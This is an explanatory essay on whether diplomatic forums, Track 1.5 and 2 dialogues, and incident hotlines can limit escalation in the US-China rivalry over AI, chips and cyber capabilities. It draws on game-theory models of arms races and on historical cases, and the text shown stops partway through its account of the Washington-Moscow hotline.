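# How international and public-private forums can limit escalation in technology rivalry

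## Technology rivalry, escalation and the kinds of forum

Technology rivalry is competition between states for advantage in a technology that brings economic and military power. The main rivals today are the United States and China, and they compete above all over artificial intelligence (AI), the advanced chips that AI systems run on, and cyber capabilities, which are the means to break into computer networks or defend them. The same governments also discuss these technologies with each other in two-country meetings, at the United Nations, at summits, and in bodies that include companies and scientists. People disagree about whether these talks can keep the competition from escalating.

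Popular accounts often call the competition an arms race, but scholars tend not to, according to Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. "Technology race" is a better description because AI, unlike a nuclear warhead, has uses throughout the economy. An arms race in military AI could be one part of that broader race. The rivals may also be pursuing different goals. According to Turbov's *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026), Washington measures leadership by computing scale, market value and test scores, while Beijing measures it by how deeply AI has entered public services and industry.

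### Three ways the rivalry escalates

Escalation is a step by one side that raises the stakes or widens the contest and invites a stronger response. In *Back to the Brink*, the Dutch research institute HCSS distinguishes vertical escalation, where the same fight grows more intense, from horizontal escalation, where it spreads to another place or domain. Technology rivals often escalate horizontally, as when one government restricts chips and the other restricts metals.

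Economic escalation is the easiest kind to follow. In December 2024 China banned exports of several minerals to the United States, including gallium, germanium and antimony, in retaliation for the Biden administration's widening limits on chip sales. The next round went faster. According to the dates in *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, Washington extended its export blacklist on 29 September 2025 to foreign companies at least half owned by a listed firm, and ten days later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that much of modern electronics depends on. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, each government suspended its measure for a year.

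On 16 November 2026 the United States imposed a further restriction, requiring licences for advanced chips bound for companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. It cited a high risk that the chips would be diverted to China. The Chinese foreign ministry promised "necessary measures", as Xinhua reported in *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China could have responded more strongly by letting the suspension of its minerals ban lapse on 27 November, but it extended the suspension on 24 November.

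The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) gives several reasons why China held back. Xi had met Trump in Shenzhen the week before and would see him again in December, he wants calm abroad before a leadership congress in 2027, and nobody yet knew how strictly Washington would enforce the new rule. The leaders' meetings may well have helped, but their effect cannot be separated from that of the other factors in this episode. China also kept the option of retaliating later. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told the newspaper that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch".

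Cyber operations are harder to lay out by date because the first move is usually secret, so the sequence here is schematic. An intelligence service gets into the control network of a rival's electricity grid, perhaps only to gather information. The rival discovers the intrusion but cannot tell whether it was meant for spying or sabotage, since the same access may allow both. Its government responds by secretly gaining access to the first state's grid. In a later crisis, each state has a reason to use its access before the other cuts it off. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point to a worse variant, in which a state enters a confrontation overestimating its chances because it does not know that an attacker has already compromised its systems.

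In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) describes the classic, century-old chain of escalation in military deployment. To protect its sea routes Britain had to have a strong fleet, but the same fleet could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. Germany built a powerful fleet of its own. British ministers concluded that this fleet could only be an offensive weapon, because if Germany controlled the sea, it could land its army in Britain. Jervis thinks the British were right that the German fleet was aimed at them but overlooked how their own fleet looked to Germany.

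Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller conflicts now serve as testing grounds for military AI, and that what works there spreads and pushes the great powers to arm faster. They leave open whether this makes a great-power war more likely, since that depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attackers or defenders.

### Why escalation happens when nobody wants it

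The naval race is an example of the security dilemma, in which a step that makes one state safer makes another less safe, whatever the first state intended. Jervis contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours.

A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints, shows how one side in a rivalry reasoned about building railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, Britain would gain a defensive advantage; if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one; if both did, the advantages would cancel out and both would have wasted the money. The memorandum therefore recommended building. It did not mention the fourth possibility, that neither side would build, which the British could at least have raised at a meeting with the Russians.

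Export controls on chips can also be described in two ways. The US government says they keep sensitive technology from restricted countries, while the Chinese foreign ministry, as reported by Xinhua, says they suppress China's high-tech industry. Both descriptions can be accurate, in which case explaining motives will not solve the problem.

A separate cause is misreading, when a government is wrong about what its rival wants or can do. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI makes this easier because it cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often miss what they are meant to measure. Two states might each believe they hold the advantage. Governments can also misread agreed wording. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, China and the United States endorsed "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", but Liu's *China and the U.S.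 Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* compares their accounts and finds that they meant different things. The White House meant competition calm enough to produce trade deals. Beijing also meant respect for its "core interests", above all Taiwan. An official who hears only the shared phrase could later mistake an ordinary disagreement for a broken promise.

The remaining causes of escalation are accidents and third parties. Schive and Banin's *Why frontier technology governance is essential in an increasingly fragmented world* warns of crises that start with an algorithm's error, without any provocation. Third parties can also widen a dispute, as the Netherlands did with the one between the United States and China. Transport Topics' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms* reports that Dutch officials tried in September 2025 to take control of Nexperia, a chipmaker in the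 Netherlands with a Chinese owner under US sanctions. China then blocked exports of chips from the company's Chinese plants.

Kempkey and colleagues put the military version of this into a simple product:

risk of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join on opposing sides × chance that their involvement escalates × (1 − chance that they de-escalate)

The first factor is a frequency, so the result is also a frequency, though Kempkey and colleagues label it a probability. A line of communication could most directly change the last factor, where a small change can have a large effect on the risk. For example, using invented numbers, if faster weapons meant that rivals de-escalated eight times in ten instead of nine, the risk would double. Kempkey and colleagues give no such figures and judge only which way each factor is likely to move.

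Lin-Greenberg (2024) argues in *Wars are not accidents* that truly inadvertent wars are rare. American leaders did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down a spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Iran's mass drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 did not start a full-scale war. Kempkey and colleagues are more worried by the Cold War record. They conclude that the superpowers avoided war because they managed a continuously high risk, helped by direct communication and hours in which to decide. The two views are compatible, since Lin-Greenberg also thinks rivals need direct or indirect contact so that each can step back and still claim success. But if most escalation is deliberate, as all the export bans of 2024 to 2026 were, a forum that only prevents accidents will not prevent most of it.

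### What a forum is

A forum is a recurring setting in which rivals talk, with known participants and an agenda. It may or may not produce agreements. A treaty is a text that binds the states that join it, and it can stay in force for years without anyone meeting. A regulator can give a company orders and punish it for disobeying, but a forum does not in itself have that power over governments.

A single summit has participants and an agenda but no fixed next meeting. The distinction between a summit and a regular forum is less clear when leaders meet as often as Trump and Xi, who met in South Korea in October 2025 and in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026, with a Florida meeting planned for December. Their meetings are fairly regular, but they depend on the two leaders personally.

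The Beijing summit did create a more regular forum, the US-China Board of Trade, which began operating in September 2026. Liu calls the new trade and investment boards "a management device" and denies that they settle anything. They are useful because they meet repeatedly, so if China delays or quietly revises a promise to buy aircraft, both sides can raise the matter again. But the Board of Trade appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which leaves out advanced chips, AI and export controls, the main subjects of the technology rivalry.

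Short of a treaty, forums can produce confidence-building measures and norms. A confidence-building measure reduces fear and misreading through contact or openness, without limiting what either side may own or build. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to sign one, a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, although the Chinese statement on it gave few details (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). A norm is an agreed standard of state behaviour that is not legally binding. Schive and Banin give the example of a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. When they wrote, 58 states had endorsed it, but they consider it insufficient because it is voluntary.

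Forums differ most visibly in who may take part.

| Kind of forum | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Two-country talks | US-China Board of Trade | Keep trade disputes from growing into crises |
| Incident channel | The US-China channel for AI-related incidents, agreed in September 2026 | Warn the other side, or ask it, about a dangerous event |
| Universal UN body | The Global Mechanism, begun in 2026, on state conduct in information and communications technologies | Give every state a voice in what counts as acceptable conduct |
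| Club of like-minded states | The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | Agree standards among members that others may later adopt |
| Public-private body | The World Economic Forum's Global Technology Retreat | Bring governments together with the companies that build the technology |
| Unofficial dialogue | The East Asia Quadrilateral Dialogue | Let experts test their picture of the other side |

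Standards can spread from one kind of forum to another. The OECD published non-binding AI principles in 2019, and Turbov notes that by 2024 they had become a baseline endorsed by the G20, which includes China and Russia. Turbov's project read 1,041 policy documents from international bodies and found them converging on aims such as accountability and data protection, though by different methods. Turbov expects this kind of agreement to outlast diplomatic disputes. It may, but the documents record what these bodies want, and two governments can both want accountable AI while cutting off each other's supplies.

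### Tracks 1, 1.5 and 2

Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks involve only officials, Track 2 talks only private experts, and Track 1.5 talks both. Joseph Montville, then at the US State Department, coined the terms Track 1 and Track 2 in 1981. Talks can move from one track to another, as they did before the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. Those contacts began with a Norwegian scholar's unofficial initiative, and governments completed the negotiations.

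Participants in Track 2 (unofficial) talks can speak without committing a government, so they can help correct one country's mistaken view of another. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* gives an example from the East Asia Quadrilateral Dialogue in Tokyo. An AI expert from a leading Chinese university explained there that hundreds of small and medium-sized Chinese firms were competing to make AI of immediate practical use, and that Chinese companies in general had cared more about applications such as robotics than about matching human intelligence in every area. But one expert cannot vouch for Beijing's intentions or make promises on its behalf. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that unofficial talks should continue but are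 no substitute for governments meeting directly. Officials, however, may not know the subject. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* attributes the stalling of a 2024 meeting in Geneva to a mismatch between political and technical counterparts, and recommends that delegations include both.

### What it means to preserve a forum

People who want to preserve a forum may mean its meetings, its membership, its mandate or the personal contacts behind it, and a forum can lose one of these while keeping others. It may go on meeting after a rival has walked out, though the meetings then no longer serve their purpose. It may keep every member but drop the hard subjects. Or the meetings may stop while the officials who used to attend still know whom to call.

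A forum sometimes has to narrow its mandate to keep meeting. Older US-China dialogues covered financial reform and climate as well as trade; the new boards, by Liu's account, are narrower. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, see a narrow scope as a strength. They read precedent as suggesting that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow subject, and gives each side something it values.

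### Steadying the contest, or slowing the scrupulous side

One view is that talks make a dangerous rivalry more stable. Sullivan argues that intense competition is the reason for diplomacy, and Godek and Elmgren want channels in place before a crisis. The Center for American Progress bases its case on mutual self-interest and expressly not on mutual trust. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends a narrow conversation about the most extreme risks of misuse, which neither government can contain alone. Rendall and colleagues go further, arguing that a race tempts both sides to skimp on safety and that if people lose control of a very capable AI system, it will matter little whose laboratory built it.

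The opposing view is that talks slow the more scrupulous side. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that if the United States limits its own AI firms, other countries will use the time to catch up or pull ahead. It adds that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention both started as talk, and that the Soviet Union joined the second but kept making biological weapons in secret. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* expresses doubt that existing agreements can be extended. In 2024 the American and Chinese governments agreed that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons, but they would probably not give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes two governments that hold high-profile dialogues while quietly trying to outdo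 each other.

These positions overlap more than their tone suggests. The R Street Institute favours talking to China, including through crisis channels, and objects only to enforceable limits. The disagreement is mostly about whether talks will drift towards promises, whether the other side will keep them, and how much a cautious country loses by going slower. Rendall and colleagues observe that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If they are right, the United States would lose less through restraint than sceptics fear. Sceptics will answer that a Chinese delegation would deny racing whether or not China was doing so.

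## Why talking could restrain a race, and when it cannot

The argument that forums limit escalation depends on four claims: rivals misjudge each other, talking gives each side information it lacked, each side believes enough of what it hears to change its mind, and a government that knows more about its rival acts with more restraint. Each claim holds only under some conditions. Much of the research on those conditions comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

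### What a change of belief can do

Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back from a dangerous line of AI development or race ahead with it. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, then holding back is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3. So a government that is 60% sure its rival will hold back will race (2.6 against 2.4), and one that is 70% sure will hold back (2.8 against 2.7). Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but they can still end up racing, for a payoff of 2 each, if each is less than two-thirds sure that the other will hold back.

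Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a deer together but may each run off after a hare. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, remarks that it "would seem easily resolved by communication". Communication would resolve it if each state knew the other's payoffs, but B might be a determined racer, a state that prefers to race whatever A does. A determined racer also gains if A holds back, so it will make the same promise as any other state, and A cannot tell from the promise which kind of state B is.

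The promise can still help if A thinks B is unlikely to be a determined racer. If A puts the chance of that at 10%, and ordinary states keep their word once both have given it, A can be 90% sure that B will hold back, which is enough for A to hold back too. If A puts the chance at 40%, it can be at most 60% sure, which is not enough, so talking doesn't help.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study a richer version of this problem, in which states differ in how much they want to arm and each knows only its own inclination. Nearly all of them would prefer that nobody arm. A few determined racers arm regardless, so the states most easily alarmed arm too, in case they are facing one. Calmer states then have to worry about both groups, and under some conditions the fear spreads until an arms race is certain. If the states can first exchange messages that are free to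 send (economists call this cheap talk), and determined racers are rare enough, there is an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side can gain by changing only its own actions) in which the chance of an arms race is close to zero. Games of this kind also always have an equilibrium in which everybody ignores the messages, so talk makes restraint possible but not certain.

### Secrets and bluffs

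States have often misjudged their rivals. On the eve of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, by Fearon's account, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan and that Japan would not dare attack. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it struck at once. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew how much its army had improved. Russia believed it was much stronger and refused any real compromise over Korea or Manchuria.

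Fearon asks why such governments do not tell each other what they know, since both lose something by going to war. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, and fighting would lose each side a tenth of the value of what they are disputing. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each, and both should prefer any division that gives each at least 40%. The range of acceptable deals is as wide as the two sides' losses from fighting added together. Fearon does not extend this argument to technology disputes, but it suggests that when escalation does little harm to those who escalate, as may be true for a government that writes a new licensing rule, the range is narrow and easy to miss.

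One reason is that the information is often more useful as a secret. Japan could not have convinced the Russians by describing its army, because they had no reason to believe the description, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A government with hidden access to a rival's electricity grid has much the same problem, because the rival can close off the access once the government describes it.

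Talking can also fail because states bluff. Fearon considers a model in which A makes a demand and B either accepts it or fights, and lets B first announce what it would fight over. If B loses nothing by making the announcement, it does best to announce whatever will produce the smallest demand, whether or not it would really fight. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement, and the risk of war is the same as it would be without one.

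Something close to this happened in July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia could not stand by if Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia or took military action against it. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had his own secrets, chiefly how strongly Germany was backing Austria, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do and used talks as cover by pretending to go along with a British proposal for a conference. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down.

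Rivals can also disagree because the world is complicated. Fearon sets such disagreements aside, on the ground that fully rational analysts with the same facts would agree, but in AI they may be common. If tests of AI systems are as imprecise as Rendall and colleagues say, a developer may not know what its own model can do, and it cannot bluff about something it does not know. Two governments could reduce this shared ignorance by comparing how they test, but doing so carries a risk. Hatz describes a historical study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The study found that more complex safety technology required closer technical work and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information along with the helpful kind.

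Fearon also names two conditions under which an announcement does carry information. The first is that a false announcement would harm the government making it. Governments can create this risk by building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, or staking a leader's standing at home on keeping the promise. The second, given in a footnote, is that the two sides deal with each other often enough, in similar enough circumstances, for a reputation to be worth protecting. This footnote is probably the paper's best argument for a regular forum over an occasional summit, because a delegation that has to meet the same counterparts on the same agenda in three months has something to lose by lying today.

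A costly signal distinguishes resolve from bluffing only if bluffers would find it too risky to send. The signals that best meet this test, such as mobilisation, also raise the risk of the war they are meant to prevent.

### Reassurance that costs something

The states in Fearon's account mostly want to look tough, but a state that wants to look peaceful must also convince others. Kydd's central result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

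The mechanism is clearest in a version with two rounds, usually with smaller stakes in the first. A benign state would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit it, while a hostile state would rather exploit it. Either kind loses if it cooperates and the other side cheats, but the hostile state also gives up a gain whenever it cooperates, so it is always the more reluctant of the two. A hostile state will still cooperate in a first round that matters very little, in order to cheat later when more is at stake. If the first round matters too much, even a benign state will not take the risk. However deep the initial distrust, the model has a range of stakes between these extremes at which only benign states cooperate. Kydd's later book explains the end of the Cold War this way: Mikhail Gorbachev took unilateral steps that an expansionist Soviet leader would not have taken.

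In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested whether people behave this way. They had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates at Purdue University, play the game for money in random pairs, with the first round ranging from a fifth to twice the size of the second. Players knew only their own type and the chance (one in three, one in two or two in three) that the other player was benign. The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicts. When the first round was smallest, benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so a cooperative move was weak evidence that the player was benign. When it was largest, they sent nearly 85%. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first was medium-sized.

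Benign pairs still often failed to cooperate. At the most favorable stakes, averaged over all levels of trust, just over 40% of them cooperated in the second round. With two-in-three odds of a benign partner, the best figure was 54%, although the model predicts that every benign pair would cooperate. With one-in-three odds, benign pairs fell into conflict 60% to 80% of the time even at middling stakes. Many players gave up money by being too suspicious. In one of the high-trust conditions, a benign player who cooperated in the first round could expect to earn 91 cents over the game, compared with 65 cents for one who did not. Players who refused to cooperate when it would have earned them more guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

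The experiment's participants were students playing for a dollar, and Yoder and Haynes accept that foreign ministry officials may be more rational. Officials may also be more suspicious, since pessimism is part of their job. The experiment still gives reason to expect that reassurance will help somewhat, but less than the theory predicts, and least between rivals who start out with little trust.

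The theory is hard to apply because steps with the right stakes are hard to find. On 24 November 2026, days after new American chip restrictions, China decided to extend the suspension of its minerals ban. This looks like a moderate conciliatory step, but China could reverse it at any time, so a government planning to retaliate in 2027 could have made the same decision and given up little. An American official could reasonably find it slightly reassuring.

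### When racing pays whatever the rival does

So far we have assumed that a state prefers shared restraint to racing alone. If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, while holding back is still worth 4p. Since p cannot be more than 1, racing is always better. Even a state that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing, because it gets 5 instead of 4. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round no information about the rival, however credible, will change what either side does.

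This is an example of the commitment problem, Fearon's other explanation for war. The two states may understand each other perfectly and agree that 4 each is better than 2 each, but neither can bind itself to the deal, and no court or police force can hold them to it.

Repetition can take the place of the police. Let the states play round after round, and let each value a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. This number, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1; it is low for a government that is impatient or expects the contest to end soon. Each state holds back until the other races, and after that it races for ever. A state that keeps the bargain gets 4 in every round, worth 4/(1 − δ) in all. A state that cheats gets 5 once and then 2 in every later round, worth 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the bargain is at least as good when

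4 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 2δ, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

That is not a demanding condition. But it assumes that the victim notices at once. If the cheating stays hidden for one extra round, the cheat collects 5 twice before retaliation begins, and the condition becomes

4 ≥ 5(1 − δ²) + 2δ², which means δ² ≥ 1/3, or δ of at least about 0.58.

The figure is about 0.69 with two rounds of delay and about 0.83 with five. Slow detection therefore prevents restraint between some governments that are patient enough to manage it when detection is quick. The arithmetic applies to any mutual promise that a state would be tempted to break alone, such as the 2015 US-China commitment against hacking for commercial gain.

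In this game, a forum helps if it shortens the time between a violation and its discovery. It can do so through an agreed exchange of data, visits by inspectors, or a standing channel through which one side can ask about something its intelligence services have seen. Most detection happens outside the meeting room. Persuading the rival of one's good intentions has no effect, and a forum that meets once a year to exchange statements of principle changes neither δ nor the delay.

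A forum can also help with false alarms, which the simple game leaves out. Suppose that in each round there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody mistakes restraint for cheating. The minimum δ needed to sustain the bargain rises only slightly, from 0.33 to 0.37, but under permanent retaliation the bargain will last only ten rounds on average before a mistake ends it. A forum where the parties can question each other before retaliating would then be valuable, provided that the answers come with evidence, since a real cheat would also say there had been a mistake.

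*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a hypothetical agreement to ban the training of AI models above a set amount of computing power. Cheating might be detected because a few large data centres hold most of the world's AI chips, measured by performance, and so few researchers can advance the frontier that a government might have trouble recruiting them in secret. But smuggled chips leave no records, states may refuse to open military sites, and better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year on the estimates Barnett cites. Once a dangerous model exists, a state may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy, even when it has. An agreement on training would therefore be easier to police than one on the use of models already built, and probably easier now than in a few years. Rendall and colleagues note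 that AI might also improve monitoring.

*Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* points out that the more strictly a state rewards cooperation and punishes cheating, the more reason a hostile rival has to behave well, and the less its good behaviour reveals about what it wants. A forum built on detecting cheating quickly may therefore keep two states restrained for years while they learn very little about each other's intentions. That may be acceptable, as long as nobody mistakes compliance for friendship.

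Repetition fails when the loser of one round may not survive to the next. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, the threat of retaliation deters neither, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Among states, the closest equivalent is a large first-strike advantage. In the earlier example, with even odds and costs of a tenth each, suppose the side that attacks first would win 65% of the time. Attacking first is then worth 0.55 to each side, and no division can give both that much. Fearon doubts that this extreme case has caused many wars. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so make other problems worse.

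A state that is pulling ahead also faces a commitment problem. It wants its rival to stay calm, but it cannot bind itself not to press its advantage later, so the rival may prefer to act while it still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this kind of problem, more than secrecy, creates a serious risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. The risk depends heavily on how long the lead would last. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who expect espionage to erase any advantage quickly. If they are right, AI rivals are in a repeated game after all, and the threat of retaliation can still deter them.

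Some deals may also need no outside enforcement. *The IAEA Solution* (named after the International Atomic Energy Agency) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side complies because it gains more by keeping the pact than by breaking it. But when the prize for coming first is large, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is the right size.

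### When knowing more makes a race worse

If talks give each side a true and complete picture of the other's progress, each may behave more dangerously than before. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) reached this result in *Racing to the Precipice*, using a small model of a race to build the first powerful AI.

Each team in the model has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

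Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Case | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, full enmity (e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, full enmity (e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
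| μ = 1, half enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The reason is clearest when every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Under full enmity, a leader who is ahead by 1 or more chooses perfect safety. A leader who is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster, because anything more careful would tempt the second team to overtake it. Learning that the race is close therefore leads the leader to take more risk. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too.

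Total ignorance is the safest condition in the model, but no forum can create it among governments that already know something about their own laboratories. The realistic comparison is therefore between the last two columns. Which of these is safer depends on enmity and on how much capability counts. With half enmity and μ = 1, full openness is safer.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

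e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m is what they call decisiveness. When m is near zero the race is almost a coin toss, and when m is very large the smallest lead settles it. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, about 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20.

When the model includes luck, the warning against openness applies only to some races. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity (0.9) and μ of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. In an uncertain race (low m), cutting safety does little to improve a state's chances, and a state that can see it is far behind has no reason to gamble. In a decisive race (high m) between close rivals, each can see that slightly less safety might win it the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*,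 another model of such races, also finds the danger concentrated where the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is close behind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would feel beaten and give way. American leaders could not check the claim, and they built faster. When they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Honest disclosure might have prevented some of this. Sputnik, the first satellite, illustrates the opposite effect. The Soviet Union launched it publicly in October 1957, showing the Americans that they were behind in a close race, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme he had neglected.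 These cases show that both effects are possible, but they hardly show that the model can predict which will be stronger. Both cases began in the same month between the same two governments, and only in hindsight can we attribute one to secrecy and the other to openness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure how decisive the AI race is, but suggest that decisiveness is low in early research and high when the path to success is clear. In 2023 they cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away, and they warned against hype. Rendall and colleagues now find that many people expect AI with general human ability within ten years. If governments share that expectation and think a small lead will decide the race, disclosing in detail who is ahead is riskier now than it was in 2023.

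Neither model lets the rivals make agreements, which limits the conclusions we can draw about forums. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that information plays a different role when states can make their conduct depend on each other's, as in the repeated game. A report on a rival's progress may help a government enforce an existing agreement, but may tempt it to cut corners if there is none.

The effect of talks also depends on what the rivals disclose. Lower enmity never makes either race more dangerous. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, safety also rises or stays level as states come to see a disaster as more harmful, whatever they know about each other's capabilities. Evidence of how an AI system might fail, and how badly, should therefore be safer to share than a ranking of laboratories by capability. In practice the two are hard to separate, since an account of a dangerous failure often reveals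 what the system could do.

### Shared memberships and armed disputes

Beyond the models, researchers have used historical data to test whether states that meet in more international bodies fight less. In *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, Russett, Oneal and Davis (1998) studied pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power, year by year from 1950 to 1985. They counted the intergovernmental organisations to which both states belonged. They used regression, which separates the influence of several factors, to test whether this count predicted militarised disputes (threats, displays or uses of force between states). Pairs with more shared memberships had fewer disputes, even after allowing for democracy, trade, alliances and relative power.

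A simple count of organisations gives a fisheries commission the same weight as a security council. Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom (2004), in *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?*, sorted organisations by their mandate, how developed their institutions were, and how far their members' interests already agreed. They found that membership alone did little to promote peace, and that the effect appeared mainly in security organisations with well-developed institutions and cohesive members. This fits the theory above fairly well, since an organisation with staff, procedures and a security mandate is better placed to gather facts and notice violations than one that only holds meetings.

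Existing good relations could equally explain why states that share more international organisations fight less. States that already get along join more organisations together, and they would fight less even without them. Denmark and Norway, for example, share many organisations, but these are not the only reason they are at peace. Controlling for alliances and trade removes some of this bias, but no variable fully measures how friendly two governments are. The bias can also run the other way, because fear of a clash sometimes leads rivals to set up a forum, which makes forums look less useful than they are. A better test would use forums created for reasons unrelated to how well the governments get along, but these are rare.

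These studies also count only armed disputes between two states, which would exclude the export bans of 2024 to 2026 and most cyber intrusions. The United States and China imposed those bans even though they sit together in dozens of international bodies.

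## Hotlines and incident channels

An incident channel is a standing line of contact through which one government can warn another about a dangerous event, or ask about one. It is meant for the kind of false alarm that, in the repeated game, ends a bargain both sides wanted to keep. Unlike a regular dialogue, which follows a calendar and an agenda whether or not anything has gone wrong, an incident channel may sit unused for years and then have to work within hours, possibly when the two governments are barely speaking.

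A channel has five parts: who may call, what events justify a call, who answers, how the receiver knows the message is genuine, and what each side must do next. Governments tend to announce the line but leave some of these parts vague.

### The Washington-Moscow link

During the Cuban missile crisis, the American government needed about twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter in which Khrushchev proposed a way out. The American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a faster link in June 1963 and opened it that August. It was a teleprinter line, though it is popularly imagined as a red telephone. Written messages gave translators time to work and reduced the risk of a careless remark.

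The two heads of government were to use the line in an "emergency", which the agreement left undefined. Operators staffed both ends day and night, and each government promised to deliver any message promptly to its leader, but neither promised to reply. To authenticate messages, the machines used matching code tapes that the two countries exchanged through their embassies, so a message that decoded into readable text had to come from someone holding the other copy. The operators also sent each other test messages every hour, some of them passages from literature, so they would quickly have noticed a broken line.

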